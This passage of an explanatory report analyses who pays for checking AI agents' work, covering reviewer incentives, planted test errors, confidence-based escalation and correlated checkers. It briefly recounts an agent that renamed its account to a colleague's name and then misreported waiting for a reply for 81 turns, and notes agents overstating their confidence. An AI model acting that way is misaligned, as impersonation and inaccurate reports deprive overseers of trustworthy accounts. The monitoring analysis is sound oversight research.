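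**Setting permissions.** Some developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study put a lot of effort into preparation. One kept updating a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revised a file of instructions explaining the code. Others just used the default settings. Preparation can also take less work, as it did when Garner Health adopted auto mode.

The best measurement of a shift towards experienced staff comes from an older tool, GitHub Copilot. Its 2021 preview suggested code as a person typed and supported five programming languages. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's open-source projects in those languages with its projects in others, before and after the launch. The most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer code changes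 of their own. The least active contributors made 43.5% more changes, and pull requests needed 2.4% more rework before projects accepted them. Copilot was not an agent and had no self-check of the kind discussed here, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

The evidence on agents is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people. But according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects accept agents' pull requests several times faster than people's, with less discussion per line. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found a recorded review for 71% of agents' pull requests, and only AI systems took part in 58% of those cases. People therefore left a recorded review on about 30% of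 all agents' pull requests, though they may have read more without commenting.

These findings are compatible if people work harder on the changes they do review and leave many others to machines. The unreviewed changes may be fine, in which case the cost of reviewing them has gone, or they may contain defects that somebody will have to fix later. Whether independent review has increased also depends on who counts as a reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* points out that it has become more common if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer of the agent's code. If the agent is only that developer's tool, the developer is reviewing their own work, and independent review has fallen sharply.

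**Standby.** Answering the approval prompts in OpenAI's snapshot would have taken people about an hour and a half, so the three questions that replaced them would cancel the saving only if each took about half an hour. Bainbridge's operators needed 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for a whole plant, and a developer looking at one blocked command should usually need much less. The burden of keeping someone available is harder to estimate. Passi and Singh add that organisations may name a nearby employee as the person in charge. If that employee has neither the time nor the authority to prevent a failure, they mainly take the blame for it.

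**Third parties.** Shi and DiFranzo found that 30 of their 63 documents clearly described effects on people other than the user, but only one clearly described a way to contest an action. Outsiders may not know that an agent caused their problem, so this burden is particularly easy to miss. Sometimes it is visible. Xu and colleagues recount that in January 2026 the open-source project cURL stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers. The reviewers had to do the checking that the senders had skipped. A stalled robotaxi that delayed a fire crew would burden outsiders in a similar way.

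Agents from different organisations increasingly deal with each other, which makes such costs harder to trace. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that these dealings can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Each company's self-checks could pass every action its agents take, even though the actions together harm a customer.

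**The future workforce.** *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When the participants later had to extend the work without the agent, their advantage largely disappeared. The study followed one group for a short period, so it is weak evidence about what a generation trained alongside agents will be able to do. Studies in medicine have measured lost skill more directly.

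Freelancers may be especially exposed to this cost. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that clients pay less for correcting AI-written code because they think it is easier, even though finding a plausible-looking bug can take more experience than writing the function from scratch. Freelancers mostly have to gain that experience at their own expense, whereas staff engineers can gain it through colleagues' reviews and employer-paid training.

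### Whether the total falls

Shi and DiFranzo write that the labour of verification "does not vanish" but moves. Even if that is true, the total can still fall, for instance when a company builds a rollback system once and uses it for every run. To show that self-checks save nothing, someone would have to add up the hours and losses for all five groups before and after self-checks are introduced. Shi and DiFranzo, Mitchell and colleagues, and Passi and Singh do not provide these totals.

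Xu and colleagues come closest, and their results show why a shift in cost doesn't settle the matter. Experienced developers wrote less code and reviewed more, but the projects as a whole gained code, commits and pull requests. Whether the projects benefited overall depends on how the value of an expert's lost contribution compares with that of a newcomer's extra one, and on how much work the new code will take to maintain.

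Moving work can also increase the total amount. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Some developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed are in a similar position. One reads and approves every line the agent writes, and another has to recheck the code whenever the agent fixes something, in case it has also changed something else.

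At the other extreme, *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every purpose of human code review at lower cost. It puts reviewing at 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations. For 100 developers on a 40-hour week, that is 400 to 600 hours a week, and the work moved elsewhere would have to take at least as long to cancel the saving. Extra time spent on rules and ordinary repairs seems unlikely to reach that level. But a serious failure that occupied 40 people for two weeks would take 3,200 hours, cancelling about five to eight weeks of savings.

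*The End of Code Review* also claims that agents can spread knowledge through a team, as code review is meant to do. This claim conflicts most directly with Bainbridge, who held that people learn how a system behaves by working with it and seeing the results, and that they don't retain explanations without practice. If she is right, a team could save hundreds of hours a week for years and not notice its loss of knowledge until it needs someone who understands the code.

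## The case that attention has to be paid for

Regular practice might keep reviewers as skilled as Bainbridge wanted. But economists point out that even a skilled reviewer has little reason to look for errors if they almost never find one. Looking takes effort, and an employer usually can't see whether the reviewer is making that effort. An employer who wants attention therefore has to pay for it somehow, and the price can rise as agents get better.

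In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described what they named the human-AI contracting paradox. When an AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who accepts everything is nearly always right too, so a firm that pays for good results pays a careless reviewer almost as much as a careful one. An article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways a rational firm may respond, even if a person and an AI together would produce the best results. The firm may limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. These are predictions from a theoretical model rather than observations of real firms.

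### What a reviewer gains by looking

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version of the argument and a simple case that is easy to work through. An AI gets a task wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of catching an error if there is one. Effort costs the reviewer e²/2, so each further bit of care is harder than the last. The firm pays R for a correct result and nothing for a wrong one. A result is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, so the reviewer expects to gain

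R·(1 − p·(1 − e)) − e²/2

A little more effort raises the expected pay at the rate R·p and raises the cost at the rate e. The reviewer stops where the two are equal, at e = R·p. A firm that wants effort e therefore has to pay R = e/p. For an effort of 0.5, which catches half of the AI's errors, this gives:

| AI's error rate | Pay per correct result | Expected pay per task | Smallest loss per error that justifies the review |
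|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $95 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $9,950 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $999,500 |

The effort costs the reviewer $0.125 in every row. The firm spends almost all of the money on results that would have been correct anyway, and in the last row a reviewer who never looked at anything would still expect to earn $499.50 per task. The last column compares the review with having no reviewer. At an error rate of 0.1%, half attention prevents one error in 2,000 tasks, so paying for it makes sense only if an error costs the firm at least about a million dollars. If the firm could buy the effort for the $0.125 it costs the reviewer, a loss of $250 per error would be enough to justify paying for it.

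By the same arithmetic, a firm can sometimes save money by choosing a less accurate AI. Suppose an error costs $5,000 and a fully attentive reviewer catches every error. If the AI errs 10% of the time, full attention costs the firm $10 per task. If it errs 1% of the time, full attention costs $100, while having no reviewer costs $50 in expected losses. The less accurate AI with a reviewer is then the cheapest option. If an error costs less than $1,000, the more accurate AI without a reviewer is cheaper. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes a related model by the economist Susan Athey, in which the best design may be an AI whose results go against the reviewer's preferences, giving the reviewer a reason to step in.

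The paradox disappears if the reviewer bears the whole loss. A developer who would lose $500 from an error chooses an effort of 0.5 when the agent errs 0.1% of the time, and 0.05 when the agent becomes ten times as reliable. Both are the right amount of effort, because the burden of checking more carefully would exceed the losses it prevented. Some of the habitual approval among users of coding agents may be sensible for this reason. The problem arises when the loss falls on an employer, a customer or a bystander.

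Yin and colleagues also consider alternatives to a flat rate per correct result. They prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, including results that the firm only checks at random, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p as the error rate p falls. They then allow any rule that depends only on which results were correct, such as a bonus for reaching a target or for agreeing with other reviewers. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the payment still grows without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. This is a much weaker bound, since 1/p rises a hundredfold when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while its logarithm only triples.

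The proof of the logarithmic result also requires one pay rule to sustain the effort at every error rate, but a firm that knows the error rate can adapt its rule. At 0.1%, it could pay about $824 for each batch of 1,000 tasks without an error, and nothing otherwise. The reviewer in the example would again choose an effort of 0.5, but the expected cost would be only about $0.50 per task, and would stay near that level if the firm lengthened the batches as the AI improved. The reviewer would earn nothing for about 39% of batches, which few people would accept without extra pay. More importantly, the firm would have to know whether all 1,000 results were correct, which is largely what it needs the reviewer to find out.

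Bastani and Cachon advise using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. A good self-check has a similar effect. In the example of 10,000 daily actions, the self-check flagged about 209, of which roughly one in 23 was harmful. Among the actions it let through, the rate was one in 8,900. By the formula above, half attention requires paying about $12 per correct result on the flagged actions and about $4,450 on the rest. Because the self-check makes attention much cheaper on flagged actions but much more expensive on the others, whether the firm gains depends on how well the self-check separates harmful actions from harmless ones.

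### Fines and the threat of dismissal

Both of these results assume that pay is never negative. If the firm can fine the reviewer, most of the problem goes away. Suppose it pays $0.375 for every task and charges the reviewer e/p for each error that gets through. At an error rate of 0.1%, the fine is $500 and the reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.5. An error gets through once in 2,000 tasks, so the expected fine is $0.25 per task and the firm's net cost is $0.125, which equals the reviewer's cost of effort. The expected fine and net cost are the same at every error rate. But at $0.375 per task, one fine would take the reviewer's pay from 1,333 tasks, and anyone who dislikes risk would want much more than $0.375 per task to take the job.

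Firms can threaten to dismiss a careless reviewer instead, but this only works if the job pays better than the reviewer's alternatives. Economists call the excess a rent. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, study how AI changes this rent when a firm can't impose fines. In their model, careful work always succeeds and merely adequate work succeeds with probability q. The firm gets careful work only if the wage for success is at least the difference in effort cost between careful and adequate work, divided by 1 − q. They assume that AI reduces the effort cost of adequate work more than that of careful work, which widens the difference and raises the wage needed.

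Suppose success is worth $12 to the firm, adequate work succeeds 60% of the time, and the worker has no other source of income. Without AI, careful work costs the worker $3 of effort and adequate work costs $1. The firm has to pay $5 for careful work and keeps $7, more than the $6.20 it would expect from adequate work. With AI, the effort costs fall to $2.80 and $0.40. Careful work now requires a wage of $6 and leaves the firm $6, while adequate work leaves it $6.80, so the firm chooses adequate work. Its profit falls from $7 to $6.80 and the worker's gain falls from $2 to nothing, even though AI has made both kinds of work easier.

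This outcome depends on the assumption about effort, for which Fahn and colleagues cite studies of writing, customer support and similar tasks. Approving an agent's actions probably fits the assumption well, because clicking "yes" takes almost no effort but working out what a command will do still takes a lot.

### How planted test cases change the price

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm put known errors into the reviewer's work, without saying which tasks contain them, and pay a bonus for each one caught instead of paying for accuracy. If a share s of tasks contain planted errors and the bonus is b, the reviewer chooses effort e = s·b. With planted errors in 5% of tasks and a bonus of $10, the effort is 0.5. The reviewer then catches half of the planted errors, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = $0.25 per task. The AI's error rate does not appear in the calculation. Because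 the reviewer can't tell which tasks contain planted errors, they put the same effort into the other tasks.

At an error rate of 0.1%, this remedy cuts the cost from $499.75 to $0.25. It also removes the reason for choosing a worse AI. In the example where an error cost $5,000, doubling the bonus to $20 secures full attention at an expected cost of $1 per task, compared with $10 for full attention to the worse AI under accuracy-based pay.

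Even at this price, paying for attention can cost more than it saves. As the AI improves, the cost per task stays the same, but each hour of review catches fewer real errors. At the price of half attention, each real error caught costs $5 when the AI errs 10% of the time, $50 at 1% and $500 at 0.1%. A firm whose errors cost $100 each should pay for this review at the first two rates but not at the third. Planted cases make attention affordable where failures are severe, but they don't justify checking everything an agent does.

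Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of planted errors. The firm can insert errors into the AI's output, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. It can also reuse past mistakes that reviewers corrected. These are real AI errors, but a highly accurate AI produces few of them, and mistakes from last year's model may teach reviewers to look for the wrong things. With agents, the firm also has to make sure that a planted action never runs, even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic took this precaution in its experiment with paid testers.

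If each planted case costs $5 to make, planting them in 5% of tasks adds $0.25 per task and doubles the bill. The firm could plant them in 1% of tasks and raise the bonus to $50, which keeps the expected bonus at $0.25 per task and cuts the cost of making the cases to $0.05. But a reviewer who dislikes risk values one chance at $50 less than five chances at $10, so the bonus would have to be somewhat more than $50. Planted cases also take up reviewing time. If they make up 5% of tasks, a reviewer gets through 9,500 real tasks in the time 10,000 would otherwise take.

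The firm has to add planted cases after the self-check. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. If a firm planted errors in 5% of an agent's actions before running such a classifier, only about 0.55% of what reached the reviewer would be planted, and effort would fall from 0.5 to about 0.055. Planted cases should also resemble the errors that the self-check misses, since those are the ones left for people to find. If reviewers can see that the self-check has approved an action, the planted cases need to show the same approval.

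If reviewers could recognise every planted case before making any effort, they would ignore the rest. Partial recognition weakens the incentive without removing it. Yin and colleagues simulate reviewers who think an ordinary task is only 80% as likely to be planted as the true rate implies, which reduces effort from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example. Recognition also makes the firm overestimate how many real errors reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers recognise 34% of the planted cases at a glance. Their effort on everything else falls to about 0.34, so they catch all of the obvious planted cases and about a third of the others. The firm records a catch rate of about 56%, up from 50%, while the catch rate for real errors has dropped to about 34%.

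Yin and colleagues designed their scheme mainly for data labelling, where a reviewer who rejects the AI's answer has to supply a better one. An approval prompt needs only a yes or a no, so a reviewer could catch every planted case by refusing every action. That reviewer would earn $0.50 per task with no effort, while a conscientious one would gain only $0.125 after the cost of effort. A firm that used planted cases for approvals would therefore also have to penalise wrong refusals, for example by including actions it knows to be harmless and counting refusals of those as mistakes.

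### Planted cases in medical labelling and airport screening

DiagnosUs, a commercial labelling platform run by Centaur Labs, already pays people in roughly this way. It mixes images that have known answers with images that need labels, and awards prizes based only on the known ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on the platform with 290 users, who judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous "blast" cells. One third of the images had known answers, and the best 12 users in each contest won between $1 and $30. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs.

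Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images for all users, but 20% of the known images for some users and 50% for others. In the 20% group, individual users missed around 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on around 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. In the 50% group, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of error were much closer to balanced.

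This shows that a firm can change how people treat real cases by changing only the planted ones. It is weaker evidence that planted cases make people more attentive. In the economists' model, more effort catches more errors without adding false alarms, whereas these users mostly became more willing to say "blast". People tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare, and the balanced images seem to have counteracted that tendency. Both groups were offered the same prizes, so the experiment can't show what larger prizes would have achieved. Blasts were also far more common in the experiment than errors are in a good agent's work.

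Epping and colleagues also used the images with known answers to correct the estimates of users who gave a probability instead of a yes or no. They corrected each user's estimates first, then the average of nine users. Where blasts made up 20% of the known images, the corrected averages missed about 9% of the blasts, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. Simple votes by nine users missed 28% of the blasts. Few companies would ask nine people to judge every doubtful agent action, but the correction required no extra attention from anyone.

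Epping and colleagues advise firms to measure reviewers on known cases that match real work and to train them on a separate set with more errors. A firm that used the second set for both purposes could easily overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch.

Airports have planted test cases on a much larger scale. Many countries require security checkpoints to add stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives to the images of passengers' bags. Screeners find out straight away whether they caught the planted image. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose catch rate falls too low have to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. This incentive is closer to the threat of dismissal than to a bonus.

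Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of projected threat images. The figure suggests that people can keep looking for rare things when someone regularly measures whether they do, although trained screeners looking for weapons are hardly comparable with testers answering technical prompts.

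The researchers had 51 screeners rate how convincing 600 of the images were. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, 34% had a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for threats projected onto bags and 65% for threats projected onto loose items in trays. The raters knew that every image contained a projected threat and could ask the software to outline it, so screeners at work would probably notice fewer flaws. Still, the 88% may overstate how well they would detect a real weapon, particularly one that somebody had tried to hide. Errors planted in an agent's work could likewise overstate how well reviewers catch its real errors if the planted ones were cruder.

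### Whether better AI makes people worse

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua directly tested how an AI's quality affects a reviewer's effort. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job, judging only the candidates' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which kind they had. Compared with recruiters who had the better AI, those with the weaker one spent more time on each application, were less likely to follow its recommendation automatically, and made more accurate assessments. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

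In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter looks closely only when the AI is unsure enough to make the effort worthwhile. If the recruiter considers that effort as bad as a 10% chance of a wrong decision, they follow the AI whenever it is more than 90% sure. The AI does no harm if it is useless, because the recruiter always looks, or if it is perfect, because looking is unnecessary. Joint accuracy is lower when the AI's quality is between these extremes. The model therefore predicts that the problem will go away if the AI becomes good enough.

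In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment. By his reading, recruiters made the right call 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the good one. The difference between the last two is small, and the experiment's main result comes from a different measure that includes how confident recruiters were. Alone, the weaker AI was right 75% of the time and the good AI 85%. Recruiters would have done about ten points better by always following the good AI, so inattention can't explain the loss. Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts that the result would replicate, because the descriptions of the two AIs differed only in details such as "very well" instead of "well".

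Other work supports relying on AI alone for some tasks. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which full delegation to AI did better than combinations of people and AI. But the case for a human reviewer rests on rare, severe errors, which neither experiment studied. Both measured average accuracy, which can be excellent even for an agent that deletes a database once in 100,000 actions.

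Reviewers may also put in less effort because they overrate the AI. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide their time among projects. If workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves the joint result, because they spend less time on each project and complete more of them. If they overrate it, they spend too little time on each project, and a better AI can make the result worse. Showing these reviewers how often the AI fails could help, and would probably cost less than bonuses. It wouldn't help reviewers who already know that errors are rare and put in less effort for that reason.

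### When firms stop checking

Relying on the AI and accepting its failures is the simplest of the ways out that Bastani and Cachon describe, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect it to become common. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. This gives four kinds of work:

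| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As automation gets cheaper, more work moves into the top row. If verifying that work doesn't get cheaper at the same pace, it ends up in the Runaway Risk Zone, where a firm can gain by using results that nobody has checked.

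This is most damaging when others bear part of the loss. Careful review in the earlier example cost $2 per action and prevented an average loss of $1.80. If each harmful action cost $4,000 instead of $2,000, the review would prevent $3.60 in losses and be worth its cost. But if half of that loss fell on customers, review would save the firm only $1.80, so the firm would stop reviewing. It would save $2 per action on review, while total losses rose by $3.60. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear such losses. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, add that making the users of an AI system liable can be desirable only if liability leads them to monitor the system.

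Catalini and colleagues also argue that verification will become harder to obtain, because automating junior jobs reduces the supply of future experts. Bainbridge reported a similar concern about automated plants. Catalini and colleagues regard using AI to check AI as a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots.

The paper offers a theory of where the economy is heading, and its pessimistic conclusion depends on verification continuing to require human time. Self-checks are an attempt to remove that requirement. Anthropic's experiment suggests that they succeed when the alternative is a person approving actions out of habit. Shared blind spots matter most for the errors that remain. If the agent and its checker miss the same errors, a firm may see a low error rate, conclude that human review is no longer worth paying for, and stop paying the only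 people who could have found what both missed.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement between the three views depends on five questions of fact. The first is whether an agent can tell which of its work needs a person, because the saving is largest, and attention costs least, when people see a short list with many real errors on it. The second is whether people notice the errors that self-checks leave, as the usual advice about high-stakes work assumes. The third is whether the saving remains once all costs are counted, including repairs, false alarms and lost skills. Those who think the cost moves elsewhere doubt that it does. The fourth, on which all three views depend, is whether the remaining failures occur singly or together. The fifth, raised by the economists' argument, is how much organisations spend on overseeing agents and whether any of that money pays for attention.

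## Can an agent tell which of its work needs a person?

A review is worth buying when it prevents a larger expected loss than it costs. Let p be the chance that a case is wrong, h the chance that the reviewer catches an error, L the loss if an error gets through and c the price of a review. A firm should review the case when

p × h × L > c

In the example of 10,000 daily actions, a careful review costs $2 and a harmful action costs $2,000. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions, a review is worth $2 for any action with more than a 0.11% chance of harm. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, a review is worth $2 only when the chance of harm is above 0.74%. For an action with a 0.5% chance of harm, a careful reviewer prevents $9 of expected loss and an inattentive one prevents $1.36. A firm that judged by the inattentive reviewer's record would conclude that the action doesn't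 need a person, even though a careful reviewer would save more than the $2 the review costs.

The rule saves money only if the firm can tell risky cases from safe ones. In the example, 0.1% of actions are harmful, just under the 0.11% threshold, so a firm that knew nothing else would review none. The self-check changes this by sorting the actions into a small group where about 4.3% are harmful and a large group where about 0.011% are. An agent that could accurately report its own uncertainty would do the same sorting without a second model.

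The agent would also have to consider L, but the coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested hardly did. A firm can correct for that by listing the actions that always go to a person. It's harder to correct for an agent that misjudges p.

### How much review 16 agents needed

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the earlier comparison of two agents with nearly equal accuracy but different review needs. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. READY is their procedure for measuring how much human review an agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability.

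The test used audits of hospital records. An agent received a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer that question, it had to find the patient's normal creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function), the time of the scan and the later readings, and then apply a clinical standard. It returned one of four verdicts (yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous) and stated its confidence as a percentage.

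Sixteen agents each worked through the same 750 cases, for which the researchers had correct verdicts. The researchers split the cases at random into two halves. On one half, they looked for the confidence threshold that met a reliability target at the lowest cost. Every case below the threshold went to a clinician. They then applied the same threshold to the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability still met the target.

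Reliability here is the share of all cases that end with the right verdict:

R = (1 − e)·a + e·g

where e is the share of cases that go to people, a is the agent's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and g is the share of reviewed cases that people get right. No clinicians took part. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that g was 90%.

Six of the agents compare as follows at a target of 76%. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

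| Model | Accuracy without review | Ranking score | Cases sent to people | Reliability reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% |

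Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 made about the same number of mistakes, but Sonnet's stated confidence better predicted which cases it got wrong. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the half of the cases where a model was most confident would contain about 50% of its errors. That half contained about 30% of Sonnet's errors and about 38% of GPT-5.4's. Sonnet could therefore keep more cases and still be right on about 84% of them, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

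Even a poor confidence signal saves a lot of review. If clinicians reviewed the half of the cases where Sonnet was least confident, reliability would be about 87%. If they chose cases at random, they would have to review 82% of them to reach the same reliability. For GPT-5.4, reviewing the least confident half would be as effective as reviewing a random 69%.

Across the 16 agents, accuracy and ranking score were almost unrelated, so a firm can't use an accuracy table to choose the agent that needs the least review. The review shares are also noisy. Qwen ranked its cases better than MiniMax but sent far more of them to people, because its confidence clustered on a few values and the nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no threshold short of full review was good enough. The comparison between Sonnet and GPT-5.4 doesn't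 have this problem, since Sonnet reached higher reliability with less review.

Thresholds that look good on past cases often fail on new ones. When Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds by aiming five percentage points above each target, 95% of the resulting arrangements qualified on held-out cases, compared with 46% without that margin. A firm that tunes its escalation rule on last quarter's work without testing it on new cases could easily send too few cases to people.

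### What the result assumes about reviewers

The results depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers get 90% of cases right. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis for 31 reliability targets. With those reviewers, the agents had to send an average of 53.0% of cases to people. With reviewers who get 80% right, the average rose to 76.3%, and no arrangement qualified for a target above 77.5% if it left the agent any cases to handle alone. This is because reviewers who are right 80% of the time can improve overall accuracy only on cases where the agent would be right less often.

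Worse reviewers therefore lead a firm to buy fewer reviews if it weighs each review against its price, but force it to buy more if it has promised a fixed level of reliability. In the second case, the firm may be unable to reach that level however many reviews it buys.

An agent that ranks its cases badly also needs better reviewers. Sonnet's arrangement would still have qualified for the 76% target with reviewers who got 68% of cases right, while GPT-5.4's needed reviewers who got about 81% right. The cases an agent passes to reviewers are probably harder than average, so a firm would have to measure how accurate its reviewers are on those cases.

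Requiring sound work as well as a correct verdict sends more cases to people. In 21.9% of the 12,000 runs, the agent's investigation had a serious defect, sometimes even though its verdict was correct. The agent in Passi and Singh's study had a similar problem when it treated one fly as representative of the whole group. Counting correct verdicts from defective investigations as failures raised the average share of cases sent to people from 53.0% to 69.8%.

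### Stated confidence is a poor probability

Averaged over all 16 agents, "yes" verdicts were right 85.6% of the time and "medically ambiguous" verdicts 33.6% of the time, but average stated confidence fell only from 89.4% to 79.7%. The agents were therefore overconfident by about 4 percentage points on "yes" verdicts and 46 percentage points on "medically ambiguous" ones.

READY can still work despite this because it uses confidence only to rank cases and learns the threshold from known outcomes. The rule p × h × L > c needs an actual probability. A firm that relied on the agents' stated confidence would put the chance of error at 20% for the ambiguous verdicts, when it was 66%, and would never review a case where that confidence was 100%.

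Confidence stated in whole percentages is also too coarse for rare harm. Both thresholds in the example, 0.11% and 0.74%, fall between stated confidences of 99% and 100%. The agents in the hospital audits were wrong in a quarter to a third of cases, so the audits are weak evidence of how well confidence would identify one harmful action in 1,000.

A firm could instead estimate p from its own results, by counting how often cases with a given confidence turned out wrong. This takes a lot of data when errors are rare. If the firm checked 375 cases, the size of READY's test set, and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.8%. It takes about 2,700 cases without an error to show that the rate is below 0.11%.

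Pal and Bhattacharya base escalation on the firm's records rather than the agent's own judgment. In their purchasing study, a decision goes to a person if the log holds too few examples of the same situation, if past decisions in that situation varied widely, or if the sums are large. The last condition accounts for L. The share of past cases that had taken the most common next step predicted the simulated agent's accuracy on later purchases to within 3.4 percentage points on average.

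This works best for procedures that a firm repeats many times. Even in a log of 251,734 purchasing cases, about 12.5% of decisions involved steps that occurred fewer than 1,000 times, too few to establish an error rate near 0.11%. A coding agent fixing a new bug may have no comparable cases.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

If an agent can't judge its own work well enough, a firm can add another checker. Suppose the hypothetical company adds a second self-check that also catches 89% of harmful actions. If its misses are unrelated to the first check's, the number of harmful actions that get through falls from 1.1 a day to about 0.12. If both checks miss the same actions, the number stays at 1.1 and the company pays for two checks. Real checkers probably fall between these extremes, as the testers and the classifier did in Anthropic's experiment.

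*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses such overlap between a person and an AI that advises them. Both draw on a common pool of evidence, and the overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. In the paper's theory, as the AI improves, the overlap stays about the same, provided the AI keeps drawing on the same sources. The reasoning seems to carry over to one AI model checking another. A stronger checker that reads the same command text and the same mistaken summary may reason better about them without becoming much more independent.

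Amin and colleagues also consider people who treat the AI's advice as independent when it isn't. These people count the shared evidence twice, and under some conditions they make worse decisions than they would have with no advice. A manager can make the same error by treating an agent's high confidence and a checker's approval as two separate reasons to skip a review when both rest on the same misread instruction.

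Agents sometimes fail to act on available evidence of an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyses 95 failed runs of older multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The errors typically started about a fifth of the way through the run. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

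In the paper's running example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two of its observations had shown the evidence it needed to notice the mistake.

According to the paper, an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught most of the failures, as could a fresh check of the agent's assumptions against the outside world. This is a judgement about past runs, which nobody re-ran with the extra checks. The study included only failures, so it can't show how many false alarms such a judge would raise on successful runs. A Claude model did the annotation, so the evidence about what models overlook depends on a model's reading.

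### Asking the same question again

Repeating a task and comparing the answers is an easy way to look for doubt that an agent hasn't stated. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and variants.

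The same five models got at least one answer right in every family, so many of their failures were lapses in something they could do. A firm can therefore run a task several times and send it to a person when the answers differ. Trusting answers that agree is less safe, because a model that misreads a picture the same way each time will give the same wrong answer. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers in the study, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

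The questions also show why difficulty is a poor guide to which work needs a person. A firm that let its agents handle everything easy would leave cases like these to them. The error rates don't carry over to ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong.

### Tests from outside the model

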